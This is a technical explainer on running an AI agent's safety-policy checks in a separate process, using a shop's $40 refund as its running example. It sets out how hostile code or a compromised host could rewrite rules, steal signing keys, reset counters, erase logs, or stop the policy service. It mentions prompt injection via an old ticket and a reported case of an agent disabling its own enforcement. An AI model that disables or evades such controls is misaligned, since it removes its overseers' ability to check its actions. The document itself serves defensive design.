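# Running an AI application's safety policy decisions in a separate process

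## How an AI application asks for a policy decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as sending an email, changing a database record or moving money. Developers train models to choose well, but training cannot guarantee that any given choice will be good, so they also build guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the model's training that allows, blocks or changes an input, an output or an action. In one kind, the application sends a description of an action to a policy component before taking it, and the component returns a decision on whether the organisation's policy allows it.

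The policy component can be a library inside the application or a separate program that the application reaches by sending messages. Using a separate program means protecting the messages, managing keys, and running one more service that can go down. This extra work is justified only if the separation protects something that the library would leave exposed.

### A $40 refund on order 1187

A customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a lamp from order 1187 arrived cracked. The model looks up the order and proposes a $40 refund. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls such a proposal a candidate action, meaning one that the system is about to execute and that a monitor can still block before it has any outside effect.

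Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent refund up to $50 on an order without a human's approval, but only for the customer who placed the order and only to the card used to pay for it.

The proposal first reaches the host application, which is the running program, or process, that contains the AI application, its SDK and its agent loop. The agent loop is the code that calls the model, carries out what the model proposes and feeds the result back for the next step. The SDK (software development kit) is the library that the application loads to call models, tools and, here, the policy service. The SDK has to turn "refund $40" into a description that a machine can compare with rules. It might look like this:

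| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | support agent, acting for customer 552 |
| Action | refund, $40, to the original card |
| Resource | order 1187 |
| Environment | date and time of the request |

The four headings are the typical categories in *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the standards consortium OASIS.

The request goes to the decision point, which standards documents call the policy decision point, or PDP. This component compares the request with the policy and returns a verdict, such as allow or deny, with any conditions. It can easily check that $40 is under the limit. But the request contains only the host application's claim that customer 552 placed the order, so the decision point may check the order database instead of relying on that claim. OASIS calls such a source of facts a policy information point. The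 lookup matters because wrong facts produce wrong verdicts, even when the rules are good. Palumbo and colleagues offer a formal guarantee for their own system, and one of its two conditions is that the facts supplied to the policy accurately describe what happened.

The verdict comes back as "allow", on condition that the shop emails the customer a receipt. The policy enforcement point (PEP) lets an action proceed or stops it according to the verdict. In the simplest build, the PEP is a few lines of code in the SDK that wait for the verdict and call the payment service only if the verdict is "allow". The payment service then executes the refund. In this build, it would also execute a refund that arrived without a verdict, so any path to the payment service that skips the PEP bypasses the policy check.

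### Verdicts that are neither yes nor no

OASIS defines four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that nothing in the policy covered the request, and Indeterminate means that an error prevented evaluation. Even an ordinary request can produce NotApplicable, as the draft's first worked example shows. A medical company has a single rule, which permits any action by anyone with an email address in the company's domain. A patient with an outside address asks to read his own record. The rule doesn't match him, and the policy has no rule that denies anything, so the result is NotApplicable.

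An enforcement point that blocked only on Deny would hand over the record even without permission. OASIS describes the safer design as "deny-biased", meaning that the enforcement point refuses unless it receives a permission. The shop could likewise pay a refund without permission if somebody wrote rules for cancellations and forgot refunds, or if the order database were down when the request arrived. Code that pays only on an explicit allow prevents the payment in both cases.

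OASIS calls a condition like the emailed receipt an obligation, meaning an operation that the enforcement point should perform along with enforcing the verdict. Under the draft, an enforcement point must deny access unless it understands, and can discharge, every obligation that comes with the verdict. The SDK must therefore deny access if it cannot parse a condition attached to an allow verdict. OASIS does not define the operations, so the policy writers and the developers of the enforcement point have to agree on them beforehand.

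Often more than one team has rules about the same refund. For example, the support team permits refunds up to $50, while the fraud team denies refunds on accounts it has flagged. The policy then needs a procedure for combining the results. A standard one is deny-overrides, under which a single denial outweighs any number of permissions. Palumbo and colleagues also use deny-overrides, and the operator chooses a default for actions that no rule allows or denies.

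### Rules and classifiers

The refund policy so far is a rule-based authorisation check: it tests stated facts against stated conditions. Palumbo and colleagues write such rules in Datalog, a logic language that grew out of database research. In their notation the shop's limit would read roughly as follows:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), amount(a) > 50, not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule denies action *a* if it is a refund, exceeds $50 and has no approval. The Datalog variant used here guarantees that evaluation on a finite set of facts terminates and gives one result, so the same request against the same facts always gets the same verdict.

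A classifier is a model that reads text and estimates whether it belongs to some category, such as abuse or an attempt to plant instructions for the agent in a customer's message. It usually produces a score, and somebody picks a threshold, with errors on both sides of it. A classifier can estimate whether the complaint about the lamp is really an attempt to steer the agent, which no rule about amounts and cards can determine.

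A decision point can use rules, classifiers, or both. FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, lets policy authors call outside functions, including classifiers, from their rules. They tested it on simulated airline and retail customer service. The retail rules depend on the state of the system, such as the original payment method for an order, while the airline rules depend partly on the conversation, such as the reason a customer gives for cancelling. Facts from the conversation are less reliable because they have to be extracted from free text and the customer may not be telling the truth.

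Moving either kind of check into its own process does not make it more accurate. A classifier that misses one attack in ten will still miss one in ten. Mistakes in rules also remain. Palumbo and colleagues point out that their system will permit an unsafe action if the policy permits it. They use a language model to translate an English policy into Datalog, and they warn that the translation may omit a clause or add a rule that the original does not support, so someone must validate it before use.

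### Where the two roles come from

The split between deciding and enforcing is much older than AI agents. Many programmers know it from XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, which became an OASIS standard in February 2003. The terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point" are older than XACML. In a 2010 draft of XACML's third version, OASIS credits them to joint work by the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Distributed Management Task Force, and matches them to the "access decision function" and "access enforcement function" in a 1996 ISO standard.

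*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) described this arrangement for network routers. Applications could ask a network to reserve bandwidth for them, and operators wanted some control over who got it. In the basic design, the enforcement point runs on the router and sends a request to a decision point on a policy server. The decision point returns a decision, which the enforcement point must enforce. Some of the details would apply to the refund with little change. The enforcement point has to consult the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can escape the policy by omitting it. The two components should be able to verify each other's identity before they communicate. The decision point may also send a later message that changes its decision.

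OASIS's case for a common policy language is mostly administrative. A large company enforces its policy in many places (mail, remote access, web servers), and if staff configure each one separately, changing the policy is expensive and nobody can see the whole of it. Sharing one policy across many enforcement points solves these problems just as well if every application loads the decision point as a library. The 2010 draft also covers security, and its threat model lists the replay, insertion, deletion and modification of messages. But the decision and enforcement roles can be separate without being in different programs. Yavatkar and colleagues show the decision point on a remote server in one configuration and both components on the same network node in another, and a developer could build both as functions in a single file.

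### Processes and trust domains

Putting the two roles in separate programs matters because separate programs normally don't share memory. A process is a running program and the resources that the operating system assigns to it. One of those resources is its address space, the range of memory addresses that its code can use. Everything the host application loads, including the shop's own code, the SDK and every third-party package, normally shares one address space, and the operating system doesn't isolate these parts from each other. If the decision point is a library in that address space, hostile code in any of those packages may be able to rewrite the $50 limit or change a deny to an allow.

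A decision point that runs in a separate process has its own address space, whether it is on the same machine as the application or a different one. The application can then influence the decision point only by sending it messages or through other access that the operating system grants.

A trust domain is a set of components that one compromise or one administrator can control together. Two processes can easily belong to the same trust domain. If the account that runs the shop's application can also edit the policy file or restart the decision point with different settings, an attacker who takes over the application also gains control of the decision point.

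### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known work on protection against a hostile program. It was a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report's panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run programs that subverted the machine's controls. An agent's host application is in a loosely similar position to that user's, because it has legitimate access to the payment service and text from a stranger can influence what it tries next.

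Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user or program is allowed to do. It must meet three requirements.

1. It is always invoked. If some programs run without the check, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, and they must then meet the other requirements themselves.
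2. It is protected from tampering. If a user can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
3. It is small enough to verify, by analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can show that it works correctly in all cases.

The report applies these requirements to a real system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is treated as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. To show that the system could be tampered with, Anderson cites penetration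 exercises that had already succeeded against it.

In the refund example, the reference monitor is the decision point and the enforcement point together, because even a decision point that nobody can corrupt cannot stop a payment by itself. Palumbo and colleagues similarly include the instrumentation among the components that must be trusted for their guarantee to hold. The instrumentation is the code that hooks into the agent framework's calls and holds each one until a decision arrives. Besides faithful facts, the guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means that the monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect. This is Anderson's "always invoked" requirement applied to agents.

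Anderson also lists the concept's assumptions, including reliable identification of users, physical security and protected communication between users and the system. A decision point inside the application receives requests by function call, so it has little need of protected communication. When it runs in a separate process, requests and verdicts travel as messages that somebody might forge, alter or repeat, and none of the three requirements covers that risk.

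A separate process most plausibly meets Anderson's requirement for tamper resistance, since the operating system normally keeps one process from writing to another's memory. It does not make the host application ask for a decision before making a payment, so the requirement that every action be checked needs something else. Whether the decision point is small enough depends on what it contains. A reviewer can examine a short policy program without reading the whole application and its packages, but a decision point that contains a large neural classifier is not small in Anderson's sense, wherever it runs.

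## What a process boundary protects

A decision point has to keep five things intact: its code, its policy, its keys, its counters and session state, and its log. If it runs as a library, the shop's own code and every package its application loads can access all five.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library that checks an agent's actions against policy, by default runs its checks and audit log "in the same process" as the agent (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classifies the toolkit as application-layer middleware and recommends adding containers and network policies to catch escape attempts.

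Whether an attacker can exploit the shared memory depends on what the agent can do. A customer's message can steer the model, but a model that can only look up orders and propose refunds has no way to write to memory. It would need a tool that runs code, or a bug that lets its output run as code. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) makes a broader claim, that inputs which influence an agent can reach any control in the agent's address space. *aiAuthZ* (2026) similarly objects that in-process defences enforce policy inside the trust domain that the attacker influences through the model. This argument is strong for coding agents, which routinely run programs. For the shop's agent, a malicious package among the application's dependencies is a more plausible route to the shared memory than a customer's message.

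### What hostile code could change

Such a package could make the function that checks refunds against the $50 limit always return "allow", and the policy file would still look correct. Python makes this easy because a running program can replace its own functions and modules. If the decision point has its own address space, replacing functions inside the host application doesn't change the decision point's code. But if the application's account can write to the decision point's program file, an attacker can change that file, and the decision point will load the changed code the next time it restarts.

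An attacker could edit the policy instead of the code, raising the limit to $5,000 or deleting the fraud team's rule about flagged accounts. This can be harder to notice than broken code because every other rule still works. Separate memory protects the copy of the policy that the decision point has already loaded, but not the file or database that the next version will come from.

A decision point may sign its verdicts with a key. Hostile code that shares its memory can copy that key and sign its own "allow" verdicts until the shop replaces the key, even if the shop has already removed the bad package. With write access, an attacker could also replace the key that the decision point uses to check policy updates with one of their own. Keeping the decision point's memory separate prevents both attacks, as long as the keys don't reach the application some other way, such as through a shared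 configuration file.

Counters matter when a policy covers more than one action. The shop might cap refunds at $200 per customer per day. Code that can reset the running total before each request can obtain any number of $40 refunds, each of which looks legitimate by itself. Session state, such as a record that a human approved something, can be altered in the same way. A process boundary protects these values only if the decision point keeps them itself. If the SDK sends today's total with each request, the decision point relies on the host application's figure, and the boundary doesn't protect the total.

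Investigators will use the log after an attack, so an attacker has reason to delete entries from it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists tampering with audit logs as a risk and hash chains as one mitigation. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. But code that controls the process writing the log can rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, unless someone outside that process holds an earlier fingerprint or a signature. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the operator signs the chain with a key that the decision process doesn't hold.

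### Damage without an attacker

Ordinary bugs can damage the same assets. Many Python packages contain compiled C code, where a bug can write past the end of a buffer and corrupt adjacent memory, which might hold a counter or a rule. Separate address spaces confine that damage to the application.

A crash of the host application is dangerous mainly after the restart, since the application can't pay refunds while it is down. If the decision point was a library that kept its counters only in memory, the restart sets every customer's daily total back to zero, and any log entries not yet written to disk are lost. A decision point in its own process keeps the totals and those log entries when the application crashes.

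However, the split also allows the decision point to go down while the application is still running, a failure that the library build mostly avoids. The application must then fail closed, refusing refunds because it has no valid verdict. This risk is acceptable only if the developers have written and tested that refusal.

A process boundary does not prevent some accidents that are unrelated to memory, such as a developer forgetting to load any policies. In that case, Microsoft's toolkit allows every action by default, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A separate decision service with an empty policy and the same default would be just as permissive. Microsoft recommends its strict mode, which denies actions by default.

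### When both processes run as the same user

Linux and similar systems run each process under a user account, which determines much of what the process may do. The easiest way to add a decision point is to have the SDK launch it as a helper process under the application's account. The two processes then have separate memory but share a trust domain, because the operating system gives each account considerable power over its own processes.

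According to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, a process can send a signal to another process with the same user ID. If the application and the policy process share a user ID, the application can therefore send a signal that terminates the policy process. The application can also edit the policy file, read the key file and delete the log if its account owns them.

Debugging is a less obvious problem. A debugger attaches to a running process and can read and change its memory, which is just what the separate address space should prevent. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes a security module that restricts this, with four settings:

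| Setting | Who may attach to a running process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process of the same user, with exceptions such as programs that have opted out |
| 1 | By default, only the process's own ancestors, such as the program that started it |
| 2 | Only processes with a special administrative right |
| 3 | Nobody, and no one can change the setting afterwards |

Under setting 1, the shop's application can still attach to the decision point if the SDK started it, because the application is then its parent. Starting the decision point independently of the application prevents this.

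The vendor Jozu claimed at a product launch in March 2026 that an agent in its early testing had disabled policy enforcement that ran where the agent's tools could access it (Help Net Security, *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*).

### The OpenSSH model

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, had a similar problem more than twenty years ago. Its server needed superuser rights, which give almost complete control of a machine, for a few tasks such as opening a terminal for a user. The whole server process therefore ran with those rights, including the code that parsed data from strangers on the network. An attacker who exploited a bug anywhere in that process could take control of the machine.

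In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into two processes. The monitor keeps the superuser rights. An unprivileged child process handles the network traffic and must send the monitor a request for any operation that requires privilege.

The design assumes that an attacker may gain complete control of the child. Before login, the child runs under its own user ID, so it can't send signals to the monitor or debug it. The only directory it can access is empty, and it can't create files there. It never receives the server's private key. When it needs a signature, it sends the monitor a fingerprint of the data, and the monitor signs it and returns the result.

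The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request. After the key exchange it accepts only a request to check the user name, and after that it accepts login attempts. A compromised child can't skip a step by claiming to have completed it, because the monitor keeps the record. The decision point should keep the shop's daily refund total for the same reason.

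After the split, about a third of the code still ran with privilege, counting the outside libraries. Provos and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra rights, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and it assumes that bugs are spread fairly evenly. Their evidence from real vulnerabilities is more persuasive. They examined five, some of them unknown when they built the system, and concluded that the split contains all of them. One was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. An audit of the shop's own code would likewise miss bugs in the packages it installs.

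The split also required little code and had little effect on speed. Provos and colleagues altered about 950 of 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. A login took 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it, a difference well within the measurement error. They attribute this result to how little data passes between the two processes. A refund request is also small, but a decision point that classifies long documents would move more data.

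Unlike the shop's policy process, OpenSSH's monitor performs the privileged operation itself. The child process therefore can't have the operation performed without sending the monitor a request, whereas the shop's application can still call the payment service without requesting a policy decision.

A child process created in the usual Unix way begins with a copy of its parent's memory, including any secrets the parent has loaded. OpenSSH's developers have kept extending the separation between its processes, and *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into its own program, so that it has an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code that handles the rest of the connection. A decision point should likewise be its own program and load its keys only after it has started.

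### Completing the separation

The most useful single step is to give the decision point a different user account. The two processes then can't signal each other or use ordinary debugging on each other, provided the application doesn't run as the superuser, hold administrative rights to signal or debug other users' processes, or have the ability to switch to the decision point's account. OpenSSH's instructions to administrators are to reserve its unprivileged account for OpenSSH alone and lock it against logins. This advice also suits a decision point, because a second service under the same account could signal and debug it.

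The policy files should belong to yet another account, such as the one the shop's deployment system uses. The decision point needs to be able to read them, and the application needs no access. The directory needs protection too, because on Linux an account that can write to a directory can usually replace a file there even if it can't edit that file. The decision point's startup settings need the same protection, since they may determine which policy it loads. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that an attacker can't write to these settings in the process that holds their policy, and they say they did not test this assumption.

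Separate containers add more protection by giving each program its own view of the file system and running processes, much as OpenSSH gives its child an empty directory. An administrator can undo this by making the policy directory writable from both containers. Containers on one machine also normally share an operating-system kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls both sides. *Airlock* (2026) describes a design for an agent that has escaped its sandbox and controls its own kernel. The design puts the policy engine, credentials and audit service in a separate virtual machine that relies on hardware and firmware for protection. The shop's support agent probably doesn't justify that expense, but an agent that runs arbitrary code all day might.

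Some program also has to start the decision point and restart it after a crash. On Linux this supervisor is often systemd, or Kubernetes for containers. If the application's account can control the supervisor, the application can stop the decision point or restart it with a different policy, without exploiting a vulnerability. This is easy to overlook when an agent's job includes managing servers, because the credentials for that job may cover the decision point too. In Dobrin and Chmiel's deployment, the agent also won't start if it can't reach the decision point, and it halts consequential actions if the decision point stays unreachable for too long. An attacker who stops the decision point therefore causes an outage but can't obtain refunds.

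A configuration mistake can make any of these measures fail quietly. Before *release 10.4* (2026), if OpenSSH's server could not turn on part of its Linux sandbox, it logged the error and kept running. That release made the failure fatal. A decision point could check its own user account and file permissions at start-up and refuse to run if either is wrong.

### The interface becomes the target

Even when the boundary keeps the application away from the decision point's memory, files and process, an attacker who controls the application can still send the decision point any message the application is allowed to send. Provos and colleagues warned that the interface to the monitor gives an attacker "a venue of attack". A badly formed request might trigger a bug in the code that reads it, and that code runs inside the process the boundary was meant to protect.

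OpenSSH runs a separate monitor for each connection. The monitor checks every request strictly and terminates when it finds an invalid one, so only one login is lost. If a decision point serving a whole company did the same, it would go down for everyone. It is safer for a shared decision point to drop the connection and record the event.

OpenSSH's developers are still tightening these checks 23 years later. Release 10.4 made the server validate data passed between its own processes more strictly. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) limits how many signatures each server key will produce for one kind of request, and it checks the type of a key that a stranger sends before running the more complicated code that parses the key. The developers also describe receiving many bug reports from AI models or people using them. In several cases a different researcher later found the same bug independently,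 so the developers infer that attackers can probably find such bugs too. An obscure message format therefore offers a decision point little protection.

Requests that change the policy are the most sensitive. If the application can send a message that raises the refund limit, the attacker doesn't need to break into the decision point. The safest interface has no such message, but some policies have to change while the system is running. Dobrin and Chmiel's Unfireable Safety Kernel, a separate process that authorises an agent's actions, shows how to restrict those changes.

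The kernel accepts requests for decisions at addresses called enforcement routes, which its developers fix when they compile the program. No message can add a route, so an agent can't register a new capability through the kernel's interface. An operator who wants another route has to rebuild and redeploy the kernel.

A small part of the policy can change at run time, such as the list of software modules that a worker program may load. The kernel passes these updates to a sidecar, which holds that part of the policy, and applies several checks to each one:

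- The caller must have a permitted role.
- Paths may contain only certain characters.
- The number and length of the patterns in an update have upper limits.
- A screening step looks for patterns that would take an extremely long time to evaluate and so tie up the service.
- The compiled form of the patterns may not exceed 10 MiB.

These checks limit who can send an update, what form it takes and how much of the service's resources it can consume. A caller with the right role can still submit a well-formed update that is too permissive. In this system an empty set of patterns means "allow everything for this path", so a program that sends an empty list by mistake removes a restriction. Dobrin and Chmiel treat sending an empty set as a privileged operation, though making it mean "allow nothing" would be safer. In the shop, the support agent's application should hold a role that can request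 refunds and no role that can change the refund rules.

The table applies the analysis to each asset, with the running service added because an attacker may simply try to stop it.

| Asset | Threat from the host application | Does separate memory suffice? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Replace the check with one that always allows | Only for the running copy, and only without debugging rights | A different user; program files that the application can't write |
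| Policy | Raise the refund limit or delete a denial | Only for the loaded copy | Read-only files and directories; narrow roles and checks for updates |
| Keys | Copy a key and forge verdicts, or substitute another key | No, if the application can read the key file or debug the process | Key files that only the decision point can read; an interface that never exports keys |
| Counters and session state | Reset a daily total or invent an approval | No, if the application supplies the values or can edit the stored copy | Values that the decision point keeps itself, in storage closed to the application |
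| Log | Delete or alter entries | No, because the log is normally a file | Storage under another account or on another machine; signatures with an outside key |
| Running service | Stop it, or restart it with other settings | No | A different user; a supervisor closed to the application; refusal of actions while the service is down |

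## Where the decision point can run

The shop could run its decision point as a library in the host application, as a service on the same machine, as a sidecar container next to the application, or behind a gateway on another host. The refund rules could be the same in all four, but the placement affects how much else an attacker gains by taking over the application, how much of the customer's conversation the decision point can use, who can raise the $50 limit, and how long a decision on a refund takes.

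In the table, a pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together on one machine with a shared network address.

| Placement | Trust domain | Context for the refund | Who can change the $50 limit | Cost of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | The host application's | Everything the application holds, including the conversation | Anyone who can deploy or alter the application | A function call |
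| Local service | Its own, if it has its own user account, though one administrator controls the machine | What the SDK sends, plus its own lookups | The account that owns the policy files | A message between processes |
| Sidecar container | Its own files and processes, but the application's operating-system kernel | What the SDK sends, plus its own lookups | Anyone who can edit the pod's configuration or the policy files | A message inside the pod |
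| Gateway | Another machine, which can have its own administrators | The calls that pass through it, anything else the application sends, and its own lookups | The gateway's administrators | A network round trip, or two if the policy server is separate |

One configuration file normally describes every container in a pod, so a developer who can edit it to update the application can usually also remove the sidecar or point it at a different policy.

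### The case for a library

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a system that checks agents' actions should do and compares places to run it. It contains no measurements, so its ratings of the architectures are Errico's own judgement.

In AARM's SDK architecture, a hook inside the agent's runtime intercepts each tool call and either evaluates the policy there or asks a remote service to do so. The hook can read the user's original request, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and any reasoning the agent framework exposes. Errico rates this context "full" and the gateway's "limited".

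The difference would matter if a customer asked when her parcel would arrive and the agent, misled by text in an old support ticket, proposed a $40 refund. The shop's rules would permit the refund because the amount is under the limit, the order is hers and the money would go to her own card. Only the conversation shows that she never asked for a refund. AARM would have the system deny such an action, which is acceptable by itself but doesn't fit what the user wanted.

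Errico suggests measuring the fit with a "semantic distance" between the original request *r₀* and the current action *aₙ*:

```
d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))
```

Here *embed* is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, which makes the distance 0. To use invented scores, a refund might score 0.2 after "my lamp arrived cracked and I want my money back" and 0.6 after a question about delivery. Errico prescribes no threshold, so each operator has to find one by testing on sequences of actions already known to be good or bad. A refund might also score high after a customer writes only "the lamp is broken", so a strict threshold would block some legitimate refunds.

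AARM also lets the system defer a decision when it lacks information. A hook in the SDK can often resolve the deferred decision by reading more of the agent's memory or waiting for another tool's output, while a gateway may have to refer it to a person.

A second advantage of the library is that it can easily tell the model why it refused a call. *Secure Agents*, an article for developers, gives the example of an employee who asks an HR agent to cancel a supplier's contract. The amount is over $10,000, so the policy requires a manager's approval, and a policy server between the agent and the procurement system refuses the call. The agent receives only HTTP status 403, "forbidden", and takes it for a technical fault. It tries three times and then tells the employee that the procurement system isn't responding. A hook inside the agent could have returned the reason as if it were the tool's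 own reply, and the model could then have asked for approval.

This is a real failure, but it comes from the format of the refusal. A separate service can send a sentence as easily as a status code, and the gateway in *aiAuthZ* returns a reason with every denial. Running in-process doesn't guarantee a useful reason either, because somebody still has to write it. *Secure Agents* reports a test of its own hook on six cases, in which only two of the five denials named the rule responsible. The denial for a missing approval, the case in the article's opening story, came back as "no permit matched", which gives the model no indication that a manager could approve the cancellation.

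A helpful message can also lead the model to generate requests that get around the rule. After a message that refunds over $50 need approval, the model may propose two $30 refunds on the same order. The decision point should therefore apply the limit to the total refunded on the order.

A library is often easy to adopt because there is no new service to run or keep available. Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers using a supported agent framework can add its Agent Governance Toolkit with one install command and a few lines of configuration, and can start with just the policy engine. Errico nevertheless rates a gateway as less work to integrate than an SDK, because only the address of the tools changes. An SDK's hooks also need maintenance as the framework changes. The library is probably easier for one application on a supported framework, and the gateway for many applications on different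 frameworks.

A library call is also fast, and the conversation doesn't have to leave the application. A separate service that judged the whole conversation would need a copy of it, so the shop would have another system holding customers' personal data.

For the shop, the strongest argument for a library may be that it stops the most likely attack, in which a customer's message persuades the model to propose a $400 refund. The library can stop this attack because the shop's model can't run code. As long as the host application is intact, the library has a correct rule and the best access to the conversation.

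If the application is compromised, the library has neither. AARM's threat model treats the agent framework as untrusted and AARM's own components as trusted, yet the SDK architecture puts both in one process. Errico acknowledges part of the problem by rating the SDK's resistance to bypass "medium" and the gateway's "high". The specification is also inconsistent about failures. It forbids compliant systems from having a mode that skips policy evaluation when something goes wrong, but it describes the SDK as configurable to fail open or closed. It recommends failing closed, and the shop should choose that setting.

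### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's toolkit began as a library but can also run separately. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes a policy engine that intercepts an agent's tool calls. The engine compares each call with patterns that the operator configures, and uses a classifier that tries to recognise dangerous aims, such as destroying data, however the request is phrased. Depending on the policy, it then blocks the action, sends it to a person for approval or lowers the agent's trust level. More than 20 adapters connect the toolkit to agent frameworks.

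The engine keeps no state between requests, so each request carries its own context. An operator can therefore run the same engine as a library, in a sidecar or as several copies behind a load balancer. The disadvantage is that the engine relies on its caller for the context. In the blog's sample code, the application also builds the list of policies and passes it in with the request. That is harmless in a library, which shares the application's trust domain, but a separate decision point that accepted policies this way would let a compromised application choose its own rules.

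In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for stating when an agent should consult its policy. It defines eight points: when the agent starts and stops, when it receives input and gives its final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. The shop's refund check belongs before the tool call. At each point the host passes the policy engine a "snapshot" of whatever the policy needs, such as earlier tool calls or approvals. The engine returns a verdict, and the host applies it.

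Microsoft acknowledges limits in the toolkit. As of May 2026, the toolkit did not detect harmful sequences of individually permitted actions. An agent allowed to read a database and post chat messages could read the customer list and then post it. The toolkit ran inside the agent, where the whole history was available, so access to context doesn't guarantee that a policy uses it. A policy written for the June specification could catch this sequence if the host included the earlier database call in the snapshot. The toolkit's log also records whether it allowed an action but not whether the action succeeded, so the shop's log would show an allowed refund even if the payment service then rejected it.

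mosiddi also describes a sidecar deployment. One pod holds two containers, with the autonomous agent OpenClaw in the first and the toolkit in the second, and they communicate over the pod's internal network. As with any separate process, the agent's side still has to send the request and obey the answer.

### Local services and loosely named sidecars

Agent Control, an open-source system that the AI monitoring company Galileo launched in March 2026, combines a library with a separate service. According to Galileo's *Announcing Agent Control*, a developer marks a function with a decorator, a line of code that wraps the function in a check. When the function runs, the decorator requests a decision from the Agent Control server, or consults a local cache if the developer has configured one. If the answer is "deny", the SDK raises an error inside the agent's process and the function stops. Dobrin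 and Chmiel, whose kernel competes with Agent Control, correctly describe this enforcement as in-process but omit where the decision happens. According to the setup instructions in Galileo's *Create a control*, the operator can choose for each check whether evaluation runs on the server or in the client.

With the server option, Agent Control has a separate decision point and an in-process enforcement point. In the quick-start guide, the server runs on the developer's own machine as a local service. If the shop used it this way, hostile code in the application couldn't alter the server's memory, but it could remove the decorator from the refund function. If the application could write to a cache of the policy or decisions, hostile code could tamper with those too.

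The server can also return "steer", which is useful when the model has made a fixable mistake. Strands Agents' *Agent Control* documents an integration in which steering prompts the agent to rewrite its output before it continues. The shop's agent could correct a refund addressed to a new card without involving the customer. Agent Control keeps much of the library's advantage in explaining refusals while evaluating the policy on the server.

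Galileo argues that decorators can cover more than a gateway, because a gateway checks only what enters and leaves the agent. If an agent calls six internal functions, a developer can put a check on each. The shop might check the function that decides whether a complaint qualifies for a refund, before any request reaches the payment service. Each check that uses the server requires another call.

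The policy is also easy to update, because a change to a check takes effect while the application is running. Galileo expects people outside the engineering team to configure checks without changing code. The shop's fraud team could tighten a rule within minutes of noticing a scam, but anyone who got into the team's account could loosen it just as fast in every application that uses it.

Vendors use the word "sidecar" loosely, so a buyer should ask which process the policy code runs in. Authensor, for example, uses it for SafeClaw, a policy engine for AI agents. Authensor's *Sidecar Gating Pattern* first describes a "co-located process alongside the AI agent", but then explains that SafeClaw runs inside the agent's own process as an ordinary function call. Authensor acknowledges that the engine therefore shares the agent's memory and stops if the agent crashes. SafeClaw is a library by the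 definitions used here.

### What a gateway can and can't see

AARM's gateway architecture puts the check on the route between the agent and its tools. It suits agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for finding and calling tools. The agent connects to the gateway as if the gateway were the tool server. The gateway evaluates each call and forwards the ones it permits. It also receives the tools' definitions, so it can reject malformed calls, such as a refund whose amount is a word or whose order number is missing. If the gateway is down, tool calls fail unless the network offers another route to the tools.

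By default, however, the gateway receives only the calls and their results. For the customer who asked about her parcel, it receives a well-formed call to refund $40 on her own order. Errico proposes three remedies. The application can send the user's original request when the session starts, the gateway can infer the user's aim from the pattern of calls, or the gateway can get context from other parts of the application. Errico recommends the first, which works against a misled model in an intact application, but a compromised application could send a request the customer never made.

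Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a fuller arrangement built on agentgateway, a gateway for agents' traffic. Posta notes that an SDK can do the checking, but it does so in an untrusted domain. The gateway is the enforcement point, and a separate policy server running Microsoft's toolkit is the decision point. If the policy server is unreachable or returns nonsense, the gateway rejects the call by default.

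The gateway also carries the agent's calls to its language model, which recovers much of the lost context. The messages sent to the model normally include the customer's own words, so a policy could compare them with the proposed refund. Agentgateway covers four of the eight points in Microsoft's specification, those before and after model calls and tool calls, and Posta leaves the other four to the SDK. Results also pass back through the gateway, so it can remove a customer's card details from an order record before the model reads it.

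The shop could split its checks between the gateway and the SDK. The gateway can check the refund amount, who owns the order and the daily total, because these checks need only the request and the shop's databases. The SDK can check whether the customer wanted a refund, because it has access to the conversation. If the shop requires both to allow the refund, a compromised application can disable the SDK's check but can't raise the gateway's $50 limit. Errico recommends a similar combination for companies that host their own agents.

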